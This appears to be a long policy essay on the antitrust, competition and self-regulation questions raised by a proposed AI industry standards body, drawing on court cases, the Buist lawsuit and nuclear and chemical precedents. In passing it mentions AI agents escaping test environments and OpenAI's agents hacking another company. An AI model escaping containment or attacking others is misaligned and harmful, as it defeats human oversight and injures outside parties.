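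In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused ten investment banks of working together to inflate the prices of newly listed technology shares. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because four factors favoured the banks: a regulator had authority over the conduct, the regulator had used that authority, antitrust suits could produce conflicting rules, and the conduct was central to what securities law regulates. None of these factors would favour SAFA, because no agency has a comparable legal power to supervise its rules.

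A federal overseer created by executive order would probably have needed legislation to give SAFA antitrust immunity, because the immunity in *Gordon* and *Credit Suisse* came from Acts of Congress. But a regulator with real legal authority could have reviewed SAFA's rules in advance and given a court some reason to defer to them.

Informal encouragement from the White House does not give companies antitrust immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known of and approved the programme. The Supreme Court ruled that officials could not grant immunity by tacit approval. If the White House did tell the three companies to agree on standards among themselves, as 李 reported, that would not give them immunity, and neither would the voluntary September accord.

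### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his call for a slowdown, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, is in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs are from Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

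The plaintiffs claim that the four companies violated section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly, which would make a subscription worth less. They want a jury trial, treble damages and an injunction to stop the conduct. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) points out that the plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

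The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. Amodei wrote in the essay that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption, and the next day Lehane confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's reply as proof that they went ahead anyway.

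*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say the coordination began in July, when senior staff at several labs signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. But the signatories were asking governments to act, which is lawful. The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask for regulation or an exemption, and that each may slow down on its own.

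The case has two obvious weaknesses. First, a federal court will dismiss a section 1 claim unless the alleged facts plausibly suggest an agreement to act. Executives who publicly agree that AI is moving too fast may only be sharing an opinion, and Lehane spoke of cooperation on safety without mentioning a slower pace. Second, the plaintiffs will struggle to prove damages because they sued within a week of the essay, before any slowdown could have affected their subscriptions much. An injunction is somewhat easier to get because it requires only a threat of harm.

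The companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. As of early December, there was no known formal answer from them or ruling by the court.

The reported claims concern the pace of development, not testing standards. The case still affects SAFA, because the plaintiffs are using Lehane's public remark against the companies. The companies' lawyers therefore have good reason to advise against further public comments, which may partly explain the silence about SAFA since September. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs could also demand internal messages about what the companies discussed.

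### Why an agreed slowdown is different

A testing standard lets each company develop models as fast as it can, provided the models pass. It may even increase competition, because customers can compare test results and companies can compete to improve them. An agreement to slow development restricts competition directly, by limiting how quickly each company improves what it sells. Lawyers call such an agreement "naked" if it serves no other joint project, such as writing a test.

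Hovenkamp thinks a private, naked agreement to restrain innovation is the one approach unlikely to work. He argues that competitors would choose the pace of innovation that maximised their profits, which would almost certainly be much slower than the best pace for the public. He adds that a sufficiently powerful threat might lead courts to depart from their usual position.

The car industry provides a close precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution-control devices, partly so that none would gain an advantage over the others. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on whether they had broken the law. The AI companies would argue that slowing down protects the public, whereas the carmakers allegedly delayed a technology that would have protected it. That difference matters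 morally but may not help much in court, because the argument that racing is too dangerous closely resembles the one the engineers made in 1978.

It is unclear whether a court would treat an agreement to slow AI development as illegal in itself. Judges usually treat only familiar practices this way, ones whose effects they understand, and a pause to prevent a catastrophe is not one of them. Even under the rule of reason, the companies would have to identify how an agreement to compete less benefits competition.

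### SAFA's possible acts, from lowest to highest risk

The cases suggest an approximate order of legal risk, assuming that SAFA has no exemption and that its members include most of the leading developers. Hovenkamp notes that a standards body covering an entire industry usually has enough market power for a rule-of-reason claim, so the legal risk depends largely on how SAFA behaves.

| Act | Risk | What would increase it |
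|---|---|---|
| Publishing shared test methods | Low | Choosing tests because the founders' models pass them |
| Exchanging incident reports | Low to moderate | Including prices, customers or release plans |
| Refusing to certify a rival's model | Moderate | Applying stricter tests to rivals; an agreement to cut off uncertified models |
| Delaying a model until it passes a test | Moderate | A delay longer than the test requires |
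| Agreeing on release dates or a slower pace of development | High | No link to any particular test or danger |

Incident reports would usually help companies fix flaws in their own models that another lab has found in its models. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A report might explain how an agent escaped from its test environment. It would create an antitrust risk if the lab added that it had moved its next launch from January to March, because rivals could relax their own schedules. SAFA's staff could remove such details before passing the report on.

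The legal risk of refusing a certificate depends on the process as well as the result. A rival would look for evidence that SAFA gave it less time than the founders, used a stricter grader or let a competitor's employee make the decision. Insurers can make a refusal more damaging. Hovenkamp points out that they often belong to standards bodies and sometimes refuse to cover products that don't meet the standard. An insurer that made this choice independently would face fairly little legal risk, but it could still make a voluntary certificate essential for developers.

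Rules that delay releases vary the most in how defensible they are. According to Hovenkamp, members of a standards body may agree not to use a product that the body has identified as unsafe, so a rule against releasing a model that fails a sound test is defensible. A fixed waiting period for every model is harder to justify. If the tests take 20 days, a 30-day wait leaves some time for repairs, but a 90-day wait starts to look like an agreement mainly to delay releases. The legally safest arrangement would be for SAFA to publish its results and let each company decide whether to release its model.

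### The agencies and the requests for an exemption

The FTC shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He worried that the combination would protect established companies from challengers. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. SAFA as reported involves neither a new regulation nor an exemption, so his remarks do not show how the FTC would treat it.

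AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The waiver in Amodei's essay is narrower. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to create barriers that protect established companies from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) similarly dismissed it as a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

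The Justice Department has taken no known public position on SAFA. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reported that Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, had taken direct control of the department's Antitrust Division without a formal announcement. This makes the department's approach harder to predict. Companies also lost one of their main sources of advice in December 2024, when the department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

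SAFA or its founders could still describe the plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. The request would have to come before SAFA began the work in question, and none is publicly known. A favourable letter would not stop customers or rivals from suing, as the subscribers in *Buist* have done.

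Many antitrust experts seem to prefer this route to an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities, and published their replies anonymously. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade competition against safety, and cited the case of the engineers. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't say how many experts replied, so the survey gives only a rough idea of professional opinion.

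Some senators have tried to create a narrower exemption. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed one in July for AI labs that share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. In mid-September, however, the plaintiffs in *Buist* stated that Congress had enacted no exemption. The Banks and Schiff proposal might cover some of SAFA's incident reports, but it would not cover its tests, auditor qualifications or release delays.

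The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most of this work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that frontier labs have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate about a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. His argument fits the case law on testing standards, but that case law is much less reassuring for companies that want to agree on a slower pace of development.

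### The European rule

SAFA's founders also sell their models in Europe, and EU competition law applies to agreements that affect the European market, wherever the companies are based. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition by their object or effect. It lists agreements that limit or control "technical development", which an agreed AI slowdown would do almost by definition. An agreement is exempt if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

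The Commission's 2023 guidelines treat a standard as normally lawful if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. SAFA would lose this presumption if it made its rules binding on members or kept competitors out of the drafting. It could still defend the rules by showing that they did not restrict competition or that their benefits met the conditions for an exception.

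In a case about diesel cars, the European Commission distinguished between setting a standard and agreeing to hold back technology. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had held technical meetings about AdBlue, a liquid that removes harmful gases from diesel exhaust. In 2021 the Commission found that they had also agreed not to compete on cleaning the exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million but did not fine Daimler, which had revealed the cartel. It did not object to the companies' work on a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank.

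## Would SAFA shut out smaller companies and open models?

SAFA could put smaller developers at a disadvantage if big customers, insurers or cloud services began to expect its approval, even though it could not ban a model. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and that developers of open models in particular would struggle to get a say in its standards.

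A model is open if anyone can download its weights, the numbers set during training. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models but keep the weights secret.

### The objection from Cohere, Meta and Nvidia

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI systems for banks, telecoms firms and defence ministries. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Gomez published Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. He called a few dominant Silicon Valley companies "a cartel by any other name" and asked whether they should set the world's safety standards while also deciding how fast the technology advances.

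Gomez wrote that "AI needs guardrails." In his view, the dispute is over who writes the rules, who can take part and whose interests the rules protect. Two days later, The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) reported his view that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" shouldn't be in charge of making AI safe.

Gomez wrote before SAFA's name was public, and his word "cartel" describes an agreed slowdown better than a testing standard. But his question about who writes the rules applies to SAFA, because three of the largest developers are planning it. Cohere competes with all three, so Gomez has a commercial interest in the answer.

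Meta has no known public position on SAFA, but Mark Zuckerberg objected to the government's planned regulator in August. That month, in *The Future is for Everyone*, he rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" can make it safe, and called a balance of power the foundation of safety. In September he wrote that every lab already has the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he cited Meta's Muse agent, which the company had held back for several months. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he said. He still opposed an industry-wide slowdown two days after The Information's report on SAFA, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

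Openness also suits Meta's business. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta had returned to open models partly to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Nvidia has no known public position on SAFA either. In July its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted an open letter in which 25 American technology companies warned policymakers against "premature restrictions" on open models. According to 杨's *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, the signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because people can hack or misuse them and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few closed models would make these dangers worse. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when more companies run their own models.

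The founders of SAFA are divided on open models. None of them was among the first to sign a joint letter defending open weights as a normal way to release a model (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Google and OpenAI signed later (钟钧渤, 2026, *一份联名信撕裂AI圈*). Cohere signed too, which left Anthropic as the exception among the biggest AI companies (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). The letter does not oppose testing, so Google and OpenAI could support both the letter and SAFA.

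### What an audit costs a small company

Even a fair rule can favour large companies if every company pays about the same to follow it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most limited kind of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. The table applies the higher figure to two companies with invented revenues.

| | Start-up | Large lab |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $6 million | $30 billion |
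| One audit, as a share of revenue | 10% | 0.002% |
| Four audits a year, as a share of revenue | 40% | 0.008% |

The large lab would have to spend $3 billion on an audit to match the share of revenue that the start-up spends on one.

This comparison overstates the problem for a company that trains a frontier model from scratch. Such training can cost more than $100 million, and an audit would add at most 0.6% to that, so investors who could pay for the training could also pay for the audit. The audit's cost matters much more to a company that improves someone else's open model, because it might reach SAFA's threshold after spending very little.

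For a small company, waiting for an audit can cost more than the audit itself. Suppose a start-up spends $1 million a month and has only its new model to sell. A 30-day review would cost it $1 million on top of the auditor's fee, whereas Google could keep selling its previous model. SAFA could charge fees in proportion to revenue and pay auditors from a common fund, but the start-up would still have to wait.

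### Tests that suit the founders' products

Even a cheap test can favour the companies that wrote it. This can happen without bad faith, because engineers naturally write tests for the products and dangers they know.

Under the plan that Hassabis published in July, for example, assessments would check that developers put digital watermarks in AI-generated images and that their models produce readable text from which testers can follow their reasoning. Both checks have safety uses. But Google already has its own watermarking system, and anyone who downloads an open image model may be able to switch the watermark off. A model that reasons in internal numbers instead of words would do badly on the reasoning check even if it behaved well. Hassabis also wanted labs to maintain strong internal cybersecurity, which protects a closed model's weights from theft but can't protect weights that are already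 public.

SAFA's choice of which dangers to test for could also affect competition. If it tested only for hacking and biological weapons, a company whose models were unusually good at protecting personal data would get no credit for it. A critique in Tech Policy Press raises a broader concern about Google's proposal for a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, which would deal with severe risks to national security and public safety. Industry would pay for the organization and a federal agency would supervise it. The critique argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem by separating these risks from harms it would leave mostly to existing law.

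SAFA could reduce this bias by specifying the result a model must achieve and letting developers choose the method. For example, it could require a model to resist a certain share of attacks, without requiring the developer to filter requests on its own servers. It could also try each new test on outsiders' models before adopting it. If the founders' models passed far more often than others that did equally well in independent tests, the new test would probably need changing.

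### Why open models fit badly with pre-release review

A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls or can monitor. Anthropic, for example, checks requests to Claude and its answers, looks for suspicious activity and restricts accounts. Once a model's weights are public, as 钟钧渤 explains, anyone running it can remove such checks, rewrite its standing instructions or retrain it. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies.

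Developers also cannot recall open models after releasing them. Hassabis expected labs to work with the standards body to repair critical weaknesses found after release. OpenAI can change ChatGPT for all its users at once, but if Meta published a corrected version of an open model, anyone who preferred the flawed one could keep it. Because a mistake in reviewing an open model is permanent, testers would have good reason to want more time and evidence before release.

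People will also run many versions of an open model besides the one that passes the review. If the reviewed version refuses to help with a biological weapon, someone can retrain it to comply. Testers therefore have to retrain the model themselves to find out what it could do if misused.

OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how they retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even then, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. The retrained model might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with existing open models. These results helped OpenAI decide to release the weights.

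Pre-release review is therefore possible for open models, but the test has to assume that users will try to misuse them. An open model might fail such a test while an equally capable closed model passes because of its filters. That would not in itself be unfair, because the open model is easier to misuse. It would be much harder to justify failing a model for abilities already available in one people had downloaded months earlier.

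Open weights make other checks easier. A researcher who tests a closed model from outside sees mostly its final answers, and can't easily tell whether a change in behaviour comes from the weights, the hidden instructions or a filter. Anyone can study an open model's internals for as long as they like. But most researchers can only start once the weights are public, too late to stop the release.

### Would exemptions and board seats help?

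If SAFA exempts models below a benchmark threshold, as Hassabis's plan does, most small companies should avoid the cost of an audit, but how many do depends on where SAFA sets the threshold. If it covered every model within a year of the best, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, it would include an open model that was six months behind.

An exempt company would also have no certificate to show its customers. A bank choosing between a certified model and an exempt one might pick the certified model because it seemed safer, even though the exempt one was less capable of causing serious harm.

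Hassabis also wanted open-source representatives on the board, but no source reports that SAFA has adopted this idea. A single representative could easily lose every vote. Google and OpenAI have both released open models, so either could offer one of its own employees for the seat. The people who drafted the tests would also have much of the influence. Under Hassabis's plan, companies that already had frontier models would advise on the first tests, but a company that expected to reach the threshold a year later would not.

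At the G7 summit, AI companies made a similar offer to write standards jointly with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting it on condition that governments and civil society took part in the process. SAFA could likewise let smaller developers take part in writing its standards.

Meta and many developers of open models were reportedly left out of the first round. They would avoid the early costs, but the rules could be hard to change by the time they applied to these companies. The terms of membership are undecided, so a company that SAFA does not yet test might still be able to join. Inviting Meta and Cohere to help write the rules before being bound by them would answer much of Gomez's complaint, but it would slow the drafting.

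### A cheap model that crosses the threshold

None of these concessions deals well with a small developer whose open model suddenly qualifies as frontier. Meta has made this more likely by offering open models, since other developers can start from such models without paying for the original training. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) and Fortune report that Meta distilled Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer, from a stronger model. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta also promised to publish the weights of its stronger Muse Spark 1.2.

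SAFA's rules would mainly burden the developers willing to follow them. Suppose three programmers retrain a downloaded model for $50,000 and its score passes SAFA's threshold. A $600,000 audit would cost twelve times as much as the training, so they may have to give up the project if they cooperate. They could instead ignore SAFA and post the weights online, where people would copy them within hours. SAFA could publish a warning, but its members would face the legal risk of shutting out a competitor if they agreed to remove the model from their cloud services.

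SAFA could reduce the problem by testing each major open model once, in its most dangerous retrained form, and charging the company that first released it for the test. Later versions would need a new review only if they were much more capable. The three programmers could then usually rely on that audit, unless their own work had made the model much more capable.

### Would a Chinese developer take part?

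Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models. No source reports that SAFA's planners have approached any of them, and a Chinese company would have little reason to join, because it would have to show an unreleased model to a body founded by three American rivals. Earlier this year, one of those rivals, Anthropic, accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. The White House has also accused China of stealing from Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*.

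The compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan would have required a Chinese developer to pass the tests before selling in the United States. SAFA could offer such a developer only a certificate, which might still attract a company that wanted American business customers.

Once a Chinese model's weights were public, SAFA could download the model, test it without permission and publish the results, which would help an American company decide whether to use it. But the Chinese developer would have avoided the wait before release, which could delay an American competitor that followed the rules by up to a month. Zuckerberg already argues that American developers face disadvantages against Chinese ones, and he would have a stronger case if SAFA's delays applied only to companies that volunteered.

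### What happened in privacy and credit ratings

Evidence from privacy law suggests that protective rules can favour large companies, at least for a while. The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites, such as advertising and analytics firms. A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained the most relative to other suppliers.

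Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), a study of 4.1 million Android apps by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, found more lasting damage. It estimated that the law drove about a third of apps from the market and halved the number of new ones.

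The GDPR is binding and applies to companies of every size, whereas SAFA would be voluntary and cover only the most capable models, so its direct costs should fall on far fewer companies. The websites' behaviour is more relevant to SAFA. They may have kept Google partly because a famous supplier seemed safer, and SAFA's certificates could encourage customers to think the same way about its founders.

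Gomez's example is credit ratings. In 1975 the SEC recognised three rating agencies for use in its capital rules, without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Cohere points out in its post that there were still only three 25 years later. The SEC had recognised four more in the meantime, but mergers brought the number back to three. In 2006 Congress created an open registration system and several more agencies joined, but the original three still account for more than 90% of outstanding ratings.

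This history applies more closely to SAFA's auditors than to companies like Cohere, because the SEC was choosing who could rate bonds, not who could issue them. If SAFA approved a few audit firms before publishing its criteria, later entrants might never catch up.

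## Does industry self-regulation work without a government behind it?

Self-regulation has worked best in industries where a government could step in if it failed. The US nuclear industry's own inspectors are backed by a federal regulator and an insurer, and its plants have become far more reliable. A similar programme run by chemical companies had no real penalties, and it seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. AI companies have kept many of the voluntary promises made since 2023 but rewritten others in weaker terms.

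### The case for starting before there is a law

Leaders of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that companies can do useful work before a law exists. None of the three companies is known to have made the broader claim that an industry body is better off without a government overseer.

One advantage of self-regulation is speed. On 15 September, the day OpenAI confirmed its work on a standards body, Altman told a conference that companies should coordinate to "make sure we have enough time to do this safely", according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). He said accidents were unavoidable with any new technology and wanted companies to report them openly, so that the industry could learn from small failures before a catastrophic one. Three companies could agree on a form for such reports in weeks, whereas an Act of Congress can take years. The labs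 also employ many of the people who understand the models best.

Voluntary rules are also easier to correct. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary rules let companies try different approaches and can apply across countries with different legal systems. A law that comes too early may fit badly. Nick Clegg, Meta's former president of global affairs, complains that the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act before ChatGPT existed and that lawmakers then added new parts to an old bill. He called the result "a dog's dinner", according to Constantin (2026) in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*. SAFA could try out a testing rule on several models before it became law.

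### What the critics want instead

Clegg still thinks self-regulation can't last. Speaking in Amsterdam on 24 September, the day The Information reported on SAFA, he said that AI labs could not keep checking their own work for another 10 or 20 years. He saw the many cancelled data centre projects in the United States as a sign of public revolt, and expected worse unless baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability applied to everybody. Constantin reports that these standards need not include testing before release. Clegg therefore wants rules that would cover more companies than SAFA's but might demand less of each.

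Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, called for legislation in an interview broadcast three days later. He said politicians and law enforcement had to help decide on safeguards, "and that has to be a required thing" (Reuters, *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation*, 2026). He also said that "no one thinks self-regulation is enough", which is an exaggeration, since David Sacks, for one, wanted a voluntary industry body. Trump and other opponents of restrictions argue that they would give China an advantage. Gates replied that safeguards would not dramatically hinder the industry.

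Senator Bernie Sanders went further and asked for binding international rules because he did not trust technology leaders to honour their pledges, eNCA reported. By early October, Jon Stewart had also mocked the White House accord on late-night television, according to International Business Times UK's *Jon Stewart Mocks Trump Strategy on AI Self-Regulation* (2026).

None of these critics mentioned SAFA in the reported remarks, but their objection applies to it, since a company could refuse to join or leave later. How much this matters depends on what else pushes companies to behave well, and older industries provide some evidence.

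### Nuclear power: inspectors with a regulator behind them

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to it.

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff from other companies. The team watches operators at work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO does not publish the grades, but it presents them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face everyone else. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, got its title from the companies' belief that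 another serious accident at any one plant could shut down all of them.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, can't close a plant or fine its owner. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can do both, and its staff can read INPO's reports. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, so a bad grade costs a plant's owner money even if the NRC does nothing.

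The owner of the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, took INPO's criticism seriously only after the NRC had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives left in 1988.

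In the early 1980s, a typical US reactor shut down automatically because of a problem about seven times a year. By the late 1990s, this happened less than once a year. Reactors' output also rose, from less than 60% of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, 2012) linked a 10% rise in reactors' operating performance to deregulation and changes of ownership. INPO and the NRC also both failed to notice in time that acid was eating through the steel lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio. By 2002, the acid had left only a thin inner lining in one place.

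In 2011 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a body like INPO for offshore drilling, to supplement government regulation rather than replace it.

### Chemicals: fewer accidents, more pollution

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme first developed in Canada. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. At first they reported on their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association was not known to expel anyone for ignoring the codes.

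*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, tested the programme's effect on pollution using the amounts of toxic chemicals that more than 3,000 plants reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted heavily for their size and sector were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that such programmes are hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

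Companies choose whether to join, however, so members might have improved slowly for reasons unrelated to the programme. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addressed this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. It used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect how much its plants pollute. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the whole sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled between three and four years of reductions. One possible explanation is that membership reassured neighbours and officials, who then put less pressure on the company.

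The same two researchers found the opposite effect on accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which studied 2,963 plants over the same years. Their instrument was regulators' pressure on firms over pollution, which could push a firm to join but should not directly affect how often its plants had accidents. Membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 69%, or roughly three fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants.

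The most likely reason for the difference is that accidents harm the company itself, while pollution mostly harms other people. Serious accidents cost the US chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. An explosion injures a company's own workers, wrecks its equipment and makes the news, so the company benefits from following good safety advice even if nobody forces it to.

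If AI follows the same pattern, SAFA would help most with failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of a model or an agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company. It would help less with harms that outsiders bear and cannot easily trace, such as a model that makes thousands of frauds slightly more convincing.

From 2005, the chemical association required every participant in the programme to obtain independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. SAFA's planners seem to have drawn a similar lesson, since the reported design includes qualifications for outside auditors from the start.

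### How SAFA compares

Four conditions help explain why the nuclear programme did better: companies suffered for each other's accidents, they could see each other's results, bad results had consequences, and the government could act if the industry did not. The table applies these conditions to SAFA, using the accounts by Stan and 李.

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | SAFA, as reported |
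|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Strongly | Partly | Partly; rivals could also gain customers |
| Results are visible | To all the chief executives, but not the public | Members reported on themselves | Unknown |
| Bad results have consequences | Higher premiums; the NRC can close a plant | Hardly any | Not set out |
| The government could act instead | Yes, at any time | Yes; Congress passed new laws in 1986 and 1990 | Weak threat at federal level for now |

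AI companies share some of the blame for each other's accidents. After OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July, demands for federal action applied to the whole industry. But a customer who loses confidence in ChatGPT can switch to Claude, so Anthropic could gain from OpenAI's accident as well as suffer from it. Most nuclear utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so they could teach each other how to fix a fault without helping a competitor.

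The threat of federal law is weak now but could grow quickly after a serious accident. Reuters reported that some policymakers already want a "kill switch" that would let federal authorities halt AI models, and according to Stan, the EU and 21 countries jointly called on 22 September for international oversight of frontier AI. The chemical industry's experience suggests that a threat of law alone is not enough. Congress was willing to act after Bhopal, but the industry's programme still had no effective penalties and its members polluted more.

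SAFA's founders could meet two of the four conditions themselves by sharing each member's results with the other members and penalizing bad results. An insurer might provide some of the pressure that INPO gets from its regulator, but no source reports that SAFA's planners have approached one.

### How AI companies have kept earlier promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the Biden White House on matters such as outside testing, protecting model weights and sharing information about risks. Nine more had joined by July 2024. Wang and colleagues turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

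The average score was 53%. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Far fewer published evidence on promises that cost money or invited scrutiny. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is too high to fit its company scores.) Half scored zero on offering rewards to outsiders who report faults. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they gave the government non-public information about risks.

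A company earned a point only by publishing evidence, so it may have scored low because it kept its work secret, not because it broke a promise. The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without promising anything. Wang and colleagues found some promises, such as "advancing privacy", so vague that almost any action could count as keeping them.

The promises companies made around the 2024 Seoul summit were more demanding. Each company was to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Twenty companies eventually signed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them published no framework, while Stelling, Murray and colleagues name only six such companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

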